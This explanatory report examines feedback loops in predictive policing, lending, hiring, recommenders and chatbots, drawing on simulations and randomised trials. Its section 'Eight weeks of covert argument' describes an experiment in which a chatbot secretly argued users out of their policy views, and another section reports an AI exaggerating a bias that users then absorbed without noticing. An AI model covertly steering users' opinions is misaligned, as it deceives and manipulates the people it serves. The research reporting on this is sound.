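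Patrols have no effect on the data in this simulation, so the bias persists but doesn't grow. The urn model produces a similar result. If two districts have equal crime but reporting rates of 13% and 33%, and the department relies on reports alone, the patrols settle at 28% and 72%. Relying on reports keeps one district from getting all the patrols, but the split stays wrong.

Residents' crime reports may also become part of the feedback loop. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee, where residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. If heavy policing makes people less willing to call the police, forecasts for those places will fall even if crime doesn't.

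### Three hundred days in Baltimore

Predictive software replaces an older practice, hot spots policing, in which police go where recorded crime has been densest. That practice also relies on records that its own patrols help create. Semsar and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation that replayed Baltimore's crime records for 300 days from January 2019, with either 40 or 400 officers. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75% chance. In half the scenarios, residents also reported 40% of crimes. Only crimes that were detected or reported entered the next day's data.

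PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight scenarios. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in patrols relative to crime. But its patrols became more uneven across neighbourhoods over time in all eight. Patrols based on hot spot maps also became more uneven in six scenarios when the maps used the last month of records, but in only three when they used the full history. This fits the urn arithmetic, in which a system drifts faster if it discards old records or, like PredPol's, gives them less weight.

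The racial direction of the drift depended on the crime data used. When Semsar and colleagues used records of all crimes, patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol's algorithm shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods. A result from Oakland's drug records therefore may not hold for other crimes or cities.

The simulation treats the police database as a complete record of crime, so it can measure the distortion that the loop adds but not bias already in the data, such as that in Oakland's drug records. Like the Oakland and Bogotá simulations, it also assumes that patrols don't deter crime. Field trials have tried to measure this deterrent effect.

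### A creditworthy group that never gets a loan

In the lending example at the start, bad luck with five loans shut out a whole group. A lender can make the same mistake with unlimited data and no bad luck, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove with a small example. To put it in lending terms, suppose that 900 of every 1,000 applicants have a short credit history and 100 have a long one, and that all 1,000 would repay. The lender's model has a single adjustable number $\theta$, which can't be negative. It puts the chance of repayment at

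$$\sigma(\theta)\ \text{for a long history},\qquad \sigma(-\theta)\ \text{for a short one}$$

and the lender approves anyone whose chance is at least 50%.

If $\theta$ starts anywhere above zero, only the 100 people with long histories get loans. They all repay, so retraining raises $\theta$ to make repayment more probable under the model. At $\theta=3$, the model gives people with long histories a 95% chance of repaying and people with short ones 5%. Every new round of data seems to confirm the model, and the other 900 applicants never get a loan. If the lender could see how all 1,000 would behave, the best value of $\theta$ would be zero and everyone would be approved.

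This failure depends on a rigid model, in which evidence in favor of one group automatically counts against the other. A model with a separate number for each group would keep its first estimate for short histories, as in the earlier example. In both cases, the lender has to get the missing information from outside its usual approvals. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) similarly concludes that a lender who never approves anyone below its cut-off can end up with a cut-off that is too high.

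Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrained its model 400 times on 100,000 applicants per round. They took the initial scores and repayment rates from US FICO data. Each round raised an applicant's score if their true chance of repayment was above 50% and lowered it if the chance was below 50%. The change was larger for applicants the model rated more favourably.

The study compared several training methods against a benchmark lender that could see every applicant's outcome. The method that came closest to the benchmark assumes that similar people repay at similar rates, works out the range of repayment rates that rejected applicants could have, and trains against the worst case in that range. Training only on approved applicants ended further from the benchmark.

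Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference, presumably because those rounds had rejected the same kinds of people. A method that relies partly on propensity weighting diverged, perhaps because a strict cut-off gives rejected applicants no chance of approval. Predictive policing has the same problem when a district is never patrolled.

Using the cautious method requires knowing how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, which a lender with a strict cut-off can't learn from its approved loans. The main runs used the true value. In another test, the lender estimated it from a small set of randomly approved applicants, which is a form of exploration.

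Most of the people this simulated lender rejected would have defaulted. By the end, the method put their average repayment rate between about 16% and 24%. The simulation shows that missing outcomes can distort retraining even when most rejections are sound, but it does not estimate how many creditworthy people real lenders turn away.

### When a loan changes the borrower's score

Approvals also change the applicants themselves. In a model by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, borrowers gain points on their credit score if they repay and lose points if they default. If someone with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, a loan changes that score on average by

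$$\Delta(x)=c_+\,\rho(x)+c_-\,\big(1-\rho(x)\big)$$

where $c_+$ is the gain and $c_-$, a negative number, is the penalty. The change in a group's average score is the sum of these changes over everyone approved, divided by the size of the group.

Suppose a default costs the bank four times what a repayment earns it. The bank then breaks even on applicants who have an 80% chance of repaying. If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default subtracts 150, the score rises on average when the chance of repaying is above 67%. Between 67% and 80%, a loan raises the borrower's score on average but loses the bank money. Suppose also that in a group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The bank approves the applicants most likely to repay first.

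| People approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20 (the most profitable choice) | +10.5 |
| 50 | +16.1 |
| 80 | +4.9 |
| 100 | −2.6 |

A rule that requires the bank to approve equal shares of two groups could move this group to any of these rows. If approvals rise from 20 to 50, the group's average score rises more than it would without the rule. At 80 approvals, the average score ends up lower than it would without the rule, and at 100 it falls below its starting level.

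Liu and colleagues prove more generally that profit-seeking alone never lowers a group's average score if the bank only makes loans that also help the borrower's score, as it does here. They also show that rules for equal treatment can raise or lower the average. Requiring equal approval rates is most likely to cause harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the shared rate is then close to the one that suits the majority. Equalising approval rates only among people who would repay can also raise or lower the average, and it sometimes leads the bank to approve fewer of the disadvantaged group than profit-seeking alone would.

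These conclusions change if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, which might happen if it learns only from approved loans. The bank then approves too few people to begin with, so a rule that raises approvals is more likely to help.

The researchers tested the model on 301,536 real US credit scores from 2003, but they assumed how a loan would change a score. The results agreed with the theory under several assumptions about profits and score changes. The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that rejection doesn't harm the applicant's score. It also assumes that the bank knows the correct repayment rate for every score, which separates the effect of loans on people from the problem of missing outcomes. *FairSense* (2025) points out that the strength of a feedback loop between lending and credit scores depends partly on the lender's own cut-off and partly on how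 far a default lowers a score, which the lender may not control.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study what happens when the same applicants apply for loans again. A loan to an applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point earns nothing on average today. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, the bank can turn them down next time and lose nothing more. A bank that lends slightly below its break-even point for the sake of fairness can therefore earn more in the long run.

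In their runs on FICO data, this happened when the lender's costs came only from loans it had made. Once the population had responded, for every policy that gave fairness little weight there was a fairer one that was at least as good for both the lender and the applicants, and better for at least one of them. But if the lender is judged on how accurately it sorts applicants, a fall in their creditworthiness can also improve its results, presumably because clear defaulters are easy to sort. This resembles the "optimal" predictor that gains by making people easier to predict.

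### Recommendations that users always accept

*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020) ran a simulation starting from 94,157 film ratings by 1,000 users of the MovieLens dataset. In each round, a standard model predicted how users would rate films they hadn't seen and recommended 100 of them to each user. The simulation then added these films to the users' records and refitted the model. The paper measured diversity as the average distance between films on 1,128 descriptive tags, such as "futuristic" and "humorous". This distance fell about 7%, from 6.75 before the simulation to 6.30 by the tenth round, and continued to decline over 40 rounds. By then, one user's recommendations were mostly science fiction and war films.

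The simulated users watched every recommended film and gave it exactly the rating the system had predicted, so the system learned nothing new about them after the start. The average user had 94 real ratings, and ten rounds added 1,000 predicted ones, which made up over 90% of the final record. This is closer to a model trained on its own outputs than to a film site, where people skip some recommendations and dislike others. Real reactions would correct at least some of the predictions, so the 7% is not a forecast for any real service.

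Noordeh and colleagues also tried to restore a user's diversity by changing only that user's ratings. Three kinds of search failed, including one that gave high ratings to films unlike anything the user had watched. They conclude that this is infeasible, although the failed searches don't prove it.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) describes simulations in which retraining on responses to earlier recommendations made users' behaviour more alike without making the recommendations more useful to them. Simulations suit this comparison because their designers know each user's true preferences. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury and colleagues, 2020) reports that such loops also amplify popularity bias, the tendency to recommend whatever is already popular.

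### Testing the assumptions

A simulation shows that a result follows from its assumptions, which is enough to refute a general claim. The Bogotá runs refute the claim that data from outside the patrol loop must be unbiased, and the example with 900 rejected borrowers refutes the claim that more data will always correct a lender's mistake. But the size of an effect in a real city or on a real platform depends on behaviour that the researchers had to assume, though most of these assumptions could be tested.

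| Simulation | Assumption the result depends on | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug crime in Oakland | Extra patrols raise recorded crime by 20% and deter none | Crime in similar places with and without extra patrols |
| Victims' reports in Bogotá | Patrols don't affect how often victims report | Victim surveys before and after patrols change |
| Patrols in Baltimore | Police records contain every crime | Victim surveys in each neighbourhood |
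| Retrained credit model | Repayment rates change slowly between similar applicants | Outcomes of some randomly approved loans |
| Loans and later scores | Repayment and default move scores by set amounts | Later scores of applicants just above and just below a cut-off |
| Film recommendations | Users accept every film and rate it as predicted | Users' actual ratings of recommended films |

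## Randomised experiments on patrols, audiences and chatbot users

Many of these assumptions concern a single link in a loop, such as how extra patrols affect recorded crime or how recommended videos affect a viewer's opinions. Researchers can test one link by assigning the patrols or videos at random and comparing the results. Testing a whole loop is harder because they have to run several copies of the system side by side, with each copy learning only from its own past data.

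### Algorithm days and analyst days in Los Angeles

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, compared PredPol's forecasting method with human crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. For each shift, the algorithm and an analyst separately predicted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, each marking 20 boxes, 150 metres square, on a map. A random draw then decided which maps officers would use for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that they differed. Officers spent whatever spare time they had in the boxes and chose their own tactics. The trial produced 510 usable days.

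The algorithm predicted where crime would happen better than the analysts did. In the Southwest division, its boxes contained 4.7% of the crimes on days when officers used the analyst's map, and the analyst's boxes contained 2.1% on days when officers used the algorithm's. The best-known result is that patrols based on the algorithm's maps cut crime by 7.4%, while patrols based on the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

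The 7.4% doesn't come from the random draw. Mohler and colleagues estimated it by relating each day's crime to the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes, and nobody randomised those minutes. On a day with a lot of crime, officers have more calls to answer and less time to spare, which would make patrols look more effective than they are. The random draw does support a direct comparison of the two kinds of day. The paper doesn't make that comparison, but its crime counts allow a rough one:

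| Division | Crimes per day with the algorithm's maps | Crimes per day with the analyst's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days, with a margin of error of at least six points either way. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. Two of the researchers later conceded this in a follow-up paper on arrests.

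Mohler and his co-author Brantingham had co-founded PredPol, and five of the seven authors held stock in it. The other two worked for police forces that took part in the research. The R Street Institute points out this conflict of interest and contrasts the result with RAND's randomised trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no meaningful drop in property crime.

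The Los Angeles data also bear on Lum and Isaac's assumption that patrols raise recorded crime by 20%. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes (46) when officers didn't have its map and 3.9% (38) when they did. The difference could easily be chance, so the data don't rule out a rise. Still, a fall is plausible for burglary and car theft, which a visible patrol may deter and which, unlike drug possession, victims usually report. If patrols reduce recorded crime in a place, later forecasts for it will fall and the loop will partly correct itself.

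Any such correction was slow. On average, 97% of the algorithm's boxes in Southwest were in the same place the next day, compared with 27% of the analyst's. After 30 days, 62% of the algorithm's boxes and 3% of the analyst's were still there.

### Who the officers arrested

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the same trial to check whether the algorithm's maps changed the ethnic make-up of arrests. The following shares are calculated from their counts of arrests of Black, Latino and white people.

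| Division | Black or Latino share, analyst days | Black or Latino share, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| North Hollywood | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Southwest | 96.1% | 97.3% |

A test across the three divisions found no significant difference (p = 0.70). Total arrests hardly changed either. But arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days, after adjusting for the number of days. The ethnic mix there didn't change significantly, but the numbers were small.

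Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom co-founded PredPol and were directors of it, attribute the doubling to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were no higher there than in the analysts' boxes, and in Foothill they were lower. Officers also spent similar amounts of time in both kinds of box, so the explanation is plausible. But dividing by recorded crime could hide the effect the urn model describes. If officers record more offences wherever they go, arrests and recorded crimes rise together and the ratio stays the same.

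The unchanged arrest shares are weak evidence about whether the maps caused bias, because only 6% of the arrests on algorithm days took place inside the boxes. If the Black or Latino share of those arrests had risen by ten percentage points, the share across all three divisions would have risen by only 0.6 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.3.

These results are even weaker evidence about a feedback loop, because the program and the analysts made their maps from the same crime records. Every morning at four o'clock, the program refitted its model to the previous 365 days of crime reports, whichever map officers had been using. If patrols had distorted the records, the distortion would have affected both maps, and comparing days when officers used one map with days when they used the other would have missed most of it.

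The Foothill trial was also short, at 172 days. In the urn model with crime rates of 10% and 11%, one patrol a day and a 365-day memory, the higher-crime district's share of patrols would rise from 50% to only about 51% in that time. To detect a loop this slow, researchers would have to assign whole divisions or cities to one method for years and forecast crime in each from its own records.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the arrests were fair to begin with, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. The same officers made the arrests on both kinds of day, and if they or the analysts already treated some groups unfairly, an algorithm that did the same would have left the shares unchanged. The researchers also lacked data on stops and searches, and arrests make up only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public. Their conclusion covers forecasts based on a few kinds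 of reported property crime, and they say that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses arrests or discretionary offences instead. Lum and Isaac's drug records are much closer to that case.

### One song market, eight histories

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) used the design that the police trial lacked. On the study's website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The website randomly assigned the others to one of eight copies of the market, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song. Every copy began with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between copies could come only from chance and from the influence of earlier downloads on later ones.

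Different songs came out on top in different copies. Showing the counts widened the gap between hits and flops and made success harder to predict, and both effects were stronger when the website listed the songs by popularity. The standard Pólya urn behaves similarly, as each run settles on a mix of colours that nobody can predict. But the songs, unlike the balls, differed in quality, and Salganik and colleagues found that the best ones rarely did poorly.

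A follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of false popularity in an experiment with 12,207 participants. Partway through, the researchers inverted the download counts shown to some later visitors, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the inversion did not persist across the whole market. This is experimental evidence for performative prediction, at least when people can see the prediction and have little other information.

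These experiments are strong evidence that a loop can amplify luck, but they don't show that it changes people's tastes. Each visitor made one short visit, and the counts mainly influenced which songs they tried. The download records of two copies could therefore diverge even if their visitors had the same tastes, and anyone who trained a recommender on either record would be treating the effects of that copy's history as its audience's preferences.

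### Half an hour of videos, seven weeks of posts

Testing whether recommendations also change the viewer requires measuring the same people before and after. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that did this with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers altered the recommendations on an imitation of YouTube to create "filter bubbles", which show people mostly views like their own, and "rabbit holes", which lead to ever more extreme videos. Participants watched different videos as a result, but their political attitudes changed little.

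Viewing time averaged 23 minutes in the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, which is too short for the theory of degenerate loops to predict a visible effect. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, five showings would raise a 73.1% chance of a click to only about 73.6% on average. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that one session down a rabbit hole radicalises the typical viewer, but they can't rule out slow drift. Audits by automated accounts can follow a recommender for longer, but they can't measure changes in opinion because the accounts have no opinions.

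Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a much longer experiment on a real platform. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. The researchers paid US users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest had used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives these effects in standard deviations.

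| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |

The first, second and fourth effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, while none of the effects of switching it off are. Switching it on moved answers to single questions by roughly five to seven percentage points. For example, it made people 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

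Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed them more posts by conservative activists, and some people started following those activists, so they would have kept seeing such posts on the chronological feed. For a smaller group of users, the researchers checked what that feed would have contained. It would have had 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. In this feedback loop, the feed changes whom people follow and those choices shape later feeds, so removing the algorithm doesn't undo its effect.

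This could also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no political effects. Researchers switched the algorithm off for people who had already been using it, and doing the same on X had no political effect either. But the two groups on X may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, since people on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default.

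The shift on X doesn't closely match the theory of degenerate loops, in which people's existing interests grow stronger. Such a loop should have moved Democrats and Republicans further apart, but hostility between the parties didn't change. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts for both groups, so the result looks more like steering by a slanted feed. Still, Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the shift, so the feed might mainly have strengthened views that people already leaned towards. The sample was too small to settle this. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X that did change hostility between the parties, by moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down the feed.

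### Learning a bias from a machine

*How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, people looked briefly at a group of faces and judged whether the group was more sad or more happy. The first participants leaned slightly towards "sad". An AI system trained on their answers leaned further that way, and new participants who saw the AI's answers while doing the task became more likely to answer "sad".

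Biases grew more in these exchanges with AI than when people interacted only with one another. Glickman and Sharot say this happened because the AI exaggerated the bias in its training data and because people gave weight to its answers due to how they see AI. The Debrief reported that participants were less likely to follow the AI's answers when the researchers presented them as another person's. Many participants didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them. Working with an accurate AI, however, improved people's judgements.

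The study describes a "snowball effect" in which small errors grow into much larger ones. The experiments support this for one cycle, from people to AI and back to people. They don't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off if researchers trained a second AI on the newly biased answers, then a third, and so on. The participants also judged things they had no strong views about, and a fleeting impression of some faces is probably much easier to shift than an opinion on taxes.

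### Eight weeks of covert argument

In a field experiment from November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

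| Condition, compared with the ordinary chatbot | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

With about a thousand people in each group, a difference of 0.034 could easily arise if the true effect were zero, or if it were two or three times as large as that. Even at three times the size, the effect of eight weeks of covert argument would have been much smaller than that of a single conversation.

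How open an AI is about trying to persuade people is unlikely to explain how persuasive it is. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI that argues people out of conspiracy beliefs. Warning participants that it would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect, but telling the AI not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments weakened it sharply. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the amount of information matters. Over 18,978 conversations, AI was reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but after coaching, the human experts matched an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

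The difference is therefore probably due to how much persuasion users received. The openly persuasive chatbot could spend a whole conversation on the policy, while the covert one had to wait for users to raise it, and few people have much reason to discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects measured in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

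The covert chatbot also argued against what users believed, which is the opposite of what theories of feedback would predict, because a chatbot trained on users' approval is more likely to agree with them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments that tested both approaches. Conversations designed to undermine people's views made them less confident in those views for up to 21 days, but conversations designed to reinforce them had no detectable effect. That is evidence against rapid self-reinforcement, at least for political opinions, although people who already feel sure have little room to become surer.

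### How fast preferences move

Few of these results directly contradict the theories, because the theories make few predictions about speed. Jiang and colleagues chose their step size for convenience, and Wei and colleagues assumed how far tastes move in each round. But the experiments conflict with the simulated film site, where users accepted every recommendation, and with any claim that personalisation quickly drives most people to extremes.

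Short duration explains only some of the small effects. The covert chatbot changed little in eight weeks, while X's feed moved opinions several times as much in seven. One difference is that people on X saw political posts whenever they opened the app. The size of the effect also depended on what was measured. On X, views about current events moved but party loyalty didn't, and in the YouTube experiments people's viewing changed more than their attitudes. A system that learns from clicks or comparisons is trained on people's choices, so its data can change before their convictions do.

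If opinion changed steadily, the covert chatbot shifted it by about half a percentage point a month, and X's feed shifted it by three to five points a month on the questions where the feed had a clear effect. In the earlier example of two writing styles, users' tastes moved a tenth of the way towards the model's output each round, which raised the share of their choices going to the model's usual style by a little under two points in the first round. Meta produced a new version of its social chatbot about once a month. If a round also lasts a month, the example assumes a speed within the range of these two experiments, and at that speed the initially less popular style won.

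Effects on political opinions may be a poor guide to effects on tastes in chatbot answers, however. Economic policy comes up in few conversations, but tone, length and flattery are part of every reply, so users are exposed to them far more. People may also hold such tastes less firmly than their politics. None of these experiments measured whether people come to prefer the style of the chatbot they use. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots with different styles for several months, then ask them to choose between unlabelled answers in each style.

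## Tests of deliberate exploration

A system can also improve its own data by sometimes randomly choosing options that don't look best. This exploration can fill gaps in the data about untried options, but it can't correct a judge's bias because it only collects more of that judge's verdicts. It also doesn't stop people's tastes from shifting.

### Three rules for exploring

Suppose a lender earns 30 dollars on each repaid loan and loses 70 on each default, so it breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay. In the past, 3 of 5 borrowers repaid in group A, 80 of 100 in group B, and 60 of 100 in group C. A lender that never explores approves B and rejects A and C, which both have estimated repayment rates of 60%. But the estimate for A is much less certain than the estimate for C because it is based on five loans rather than a hundred.

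The simplest rule is to choose at random a small fraction of the time, for instance by approving 5% of the applicants the lender would otherwise reject. An upper confidence bound adds a bonus to each estimate, larger when there are fewer data, and treats the total as the true rate. With a bonus of one standard error (the typical size of a chance error), A's 60% becomes 82% and C's becomes 65%. Thompson sampling draws a repayment rate at random from those that fit the data and approves the applicant if the draw is at least 70%.

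| Rule | Share of A approved | Share of B approved | Share of C approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random choice at 5% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Upper confidence bound | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 26% | 98% | under 2% |

Random choice loses the most money. If C's true rate is 60%, each loan to C loses 10 dollars on average, so every 1,000 applicants from C cost the lender 500 dollars, however much it already knows about them. With the upper confidence bound, the lender skips C and concentrates on A. If A's true rate is 50%, the lender makes about six more loans before A's total falls below 70%, and loses about 120 dollars. If A's true rate is 80%, the loans make money from the start. More bad luck could still end lending to A, so standard versions let the bonus grow slowly with time.

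Thompson sampling also avoids C, but it turns away 2% of B's applicants. A lender gains nothing from those refusals, since refused applicants provide no repayment data. It can avoid them by using the draw only to approve people. The advantage of random choice and Thompson sampling over the upper confidence bound is that they give applicants known chances of approval, which propensity weighting requires.

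### Approving some rejected applicants at random

A lender that knew everyone's true chance of repaying would have no reason to randomise. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show what can go wrong when it doesn't know. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the chance that the current rule approves an applicant with characteristics $x$, and $y$ records repayment, the lender's data follow

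$$P_{\text{observed}}(x,y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x)\,\pi_0(x)\,P(x)$$

On the lender's records, a new rule that approves applicants with $\pi_0(x)=0$ would earn the same profit as one that rejects them. Retraining can therefore settle on the worse rule, as in the earlier example of 900 rejected borrowers. Kilbertus and colleagues prove only that this can happen, since a model may still predict correctly for people missing from its training data. They propose choosing approval probabilities directly to serve profit and fairness, while giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval.

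A South African lender tried something close to this in late 2004, at eight branches with about 3,000 first-time applicants (Karlan and Zinman, 2008, *Expanding Credit Access*). Loan officers approved 1,405 as usual and divided the rest into 705 clear rejections and 787 marginal cases. They then received computer instructions to approve 325 of the marginal applicants, chosen at random. The officers had a financial incentive to be cautious, and they complied only 53% of the time.

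Of the 172 borrowers who got a loan this way, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those approved as usual. The lender still made about 32 dollars per marginal loan, so exploration cost it nothing and showed that its old cut-off had been too strict.

The loans' high interest rate explains much of this. At 200% a year, someone who borrowed 1,000 rand repaid 1,470 over four months. Before staff costs, the lender would have broken even if 68% of borrowers had repaid and the rest had repaid nothing. At 20% a year, it would have needed about 96% to repay, and the same borrowers would have caused a heavy loss. The result is therefore weak evidence that exploration is profitable in ordinary bank lending.

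Six to twelve months later, the applicants the computer had picked were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the other marginal applicants, and about 6 points less likely to report hunger in their household. They also reported somewhat more stress. After one to two years, they were about 7 points more likely to have a credit score, so the experiment also made some of them visible to other lenders.

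The experiment had two gaps as a source of training data. The officers decided which of the 325 would get loans, so the 172 borrowers were probably better risks than the marginal group as a whole. The lender also made no loans to the 705 clear rejections, so it learned nothing about them. A bank then took over the lender before it could change its policy, so the trial tested one round of exploration but not the retraining that should follow. Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* describes a similar trial with a lender in Manila.

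### Interviewing unusual applicants

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied an upper confidence bound to 88,666 job applications at a large American company. Their model scores an applicant with characteristics $x$ by

$$\hat p(x)+\alpha\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^{\top}V^{-1}(x-\bar x)}$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted chance that an interview leads to a hire, $\bar x$ is the average applicant and $V$ measures how much each characteristic varies in the training data. The second term is the exploration bonus, which is larger for applicants unlike those the company has interviewed before. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.96. They compared this model with the company's recruiters and with a standard model that used only $\hat p(x)$.

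| Who picks the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model, but both did far better than the recruiters. The exploration bonus also differed from a quota. When the researchers required the standard model's selections to match the make-up of the applicant pool, its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. When they hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, Black or Hispanic applicants still made up 14% of its selections.

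These results come from past records, not a live trial. For applicants who were never interviewed, Li and colleagues inferred the outcome from similar applicants who were. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something in the résumés that the data lacked. But the company had assigned résumés to screeners at random, and applicants who got past strict screeners were no more likely to be hired than those who got past lenient ones. So the recruiters don't seem to have noticed much that the data lacked.

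The study provides less evidence that exploration improved the model's knowledge. The exploring model could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed, and over 16 months the researchers saw no sign of learning in the real data. But when they simulated a gradual rise in the hiring rate of Black applicants to 100%, the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the standard one. When they instead simulated a fall in the quality of minority applicants, the exploring model sharply reduced the number of them it chose.

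The outcome in this study, whether a candidate is hired, also depends partly on managers' opinions. If managers undervalue a group, exploration gives them more chances to reject its members. The model would then learn from those rejections to rate the group as weak, reproducing the managers' bias more precisely.

### Who bears the cost

The South African lender took a financial risk, and its borrowers took on expensive debt without knowing that chance had played a part in the lending decision. In hiring, interview slots are limited, so an exploratory interview usually takes a slot from someone whose application looks stronger. On a video platform, exploration means that viewers watch a few dull videos.

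Random loans and patrols raise objections that random recommendations don't, partly because people can skip a bad recommendation, while a default stays on a credit record and a needless police stop can end in an arrest. Random loans and patrols also violate the principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment, since two applicants with identical records may get different decisions by chance.

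The objection is weaker when exploration only gives more people an opportunity. The South African lender, for example, didn't refuse anyone who would normally have qualified. But sending an officer to a district with a low crime forecast subjects its residents to more scrutiny and leaves another district with less protection. Surveys of crime victims can fill some of the same gaps in the data without police stopping anyone.

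### Why ordinary platform tests miss the benefit

Platforms usually test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. This method measures most of the downside of exploration but little of the benefit. Suppose the test group discovers an excellent video by an unknown creator. The recommender uses their responses to start showing the video to the comparison group as well. Satisfaction then rises in both groups, although only the test group had to sit through the poor recommendations.

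Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this problem on one of the largest short-video platforms, which serves billions of users. They split the videos as well as the users, so that each group of users saw only its own group of videos. All of a creator's videos went into the same group. They also kept the two splits proportional, so that 5% of users, for example, explored 5% of the videos. If 5% of users had explored the whole collection, each new video would have received only a twentieth of the trial views it would get if all users explored.

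In one experiment, the recommender for one group reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. A video lost access to these slots after a set number of positive interactions, and the researchers counted only the interactions it attracted afterwards. Over three months, the number of videos that passed 10,000 such interactions was 48% higher than in the comparison group, and the number that passed 10 million was 54% higher. Exploration therefore found future hits as well as modest successes. The gap also widened over time, because creators in the group with reserved slots made more videos that found an audience.

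To connect this to users, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some people for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the share hidden, and the loss grew over time. The researchers conclude that enlarging the pool of discoverable videos should raise satisfaction. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because promoting obscure videos isn't the exact reverse of hiding random ones, and because they measured satisfaction using a model that predicts survey answers.

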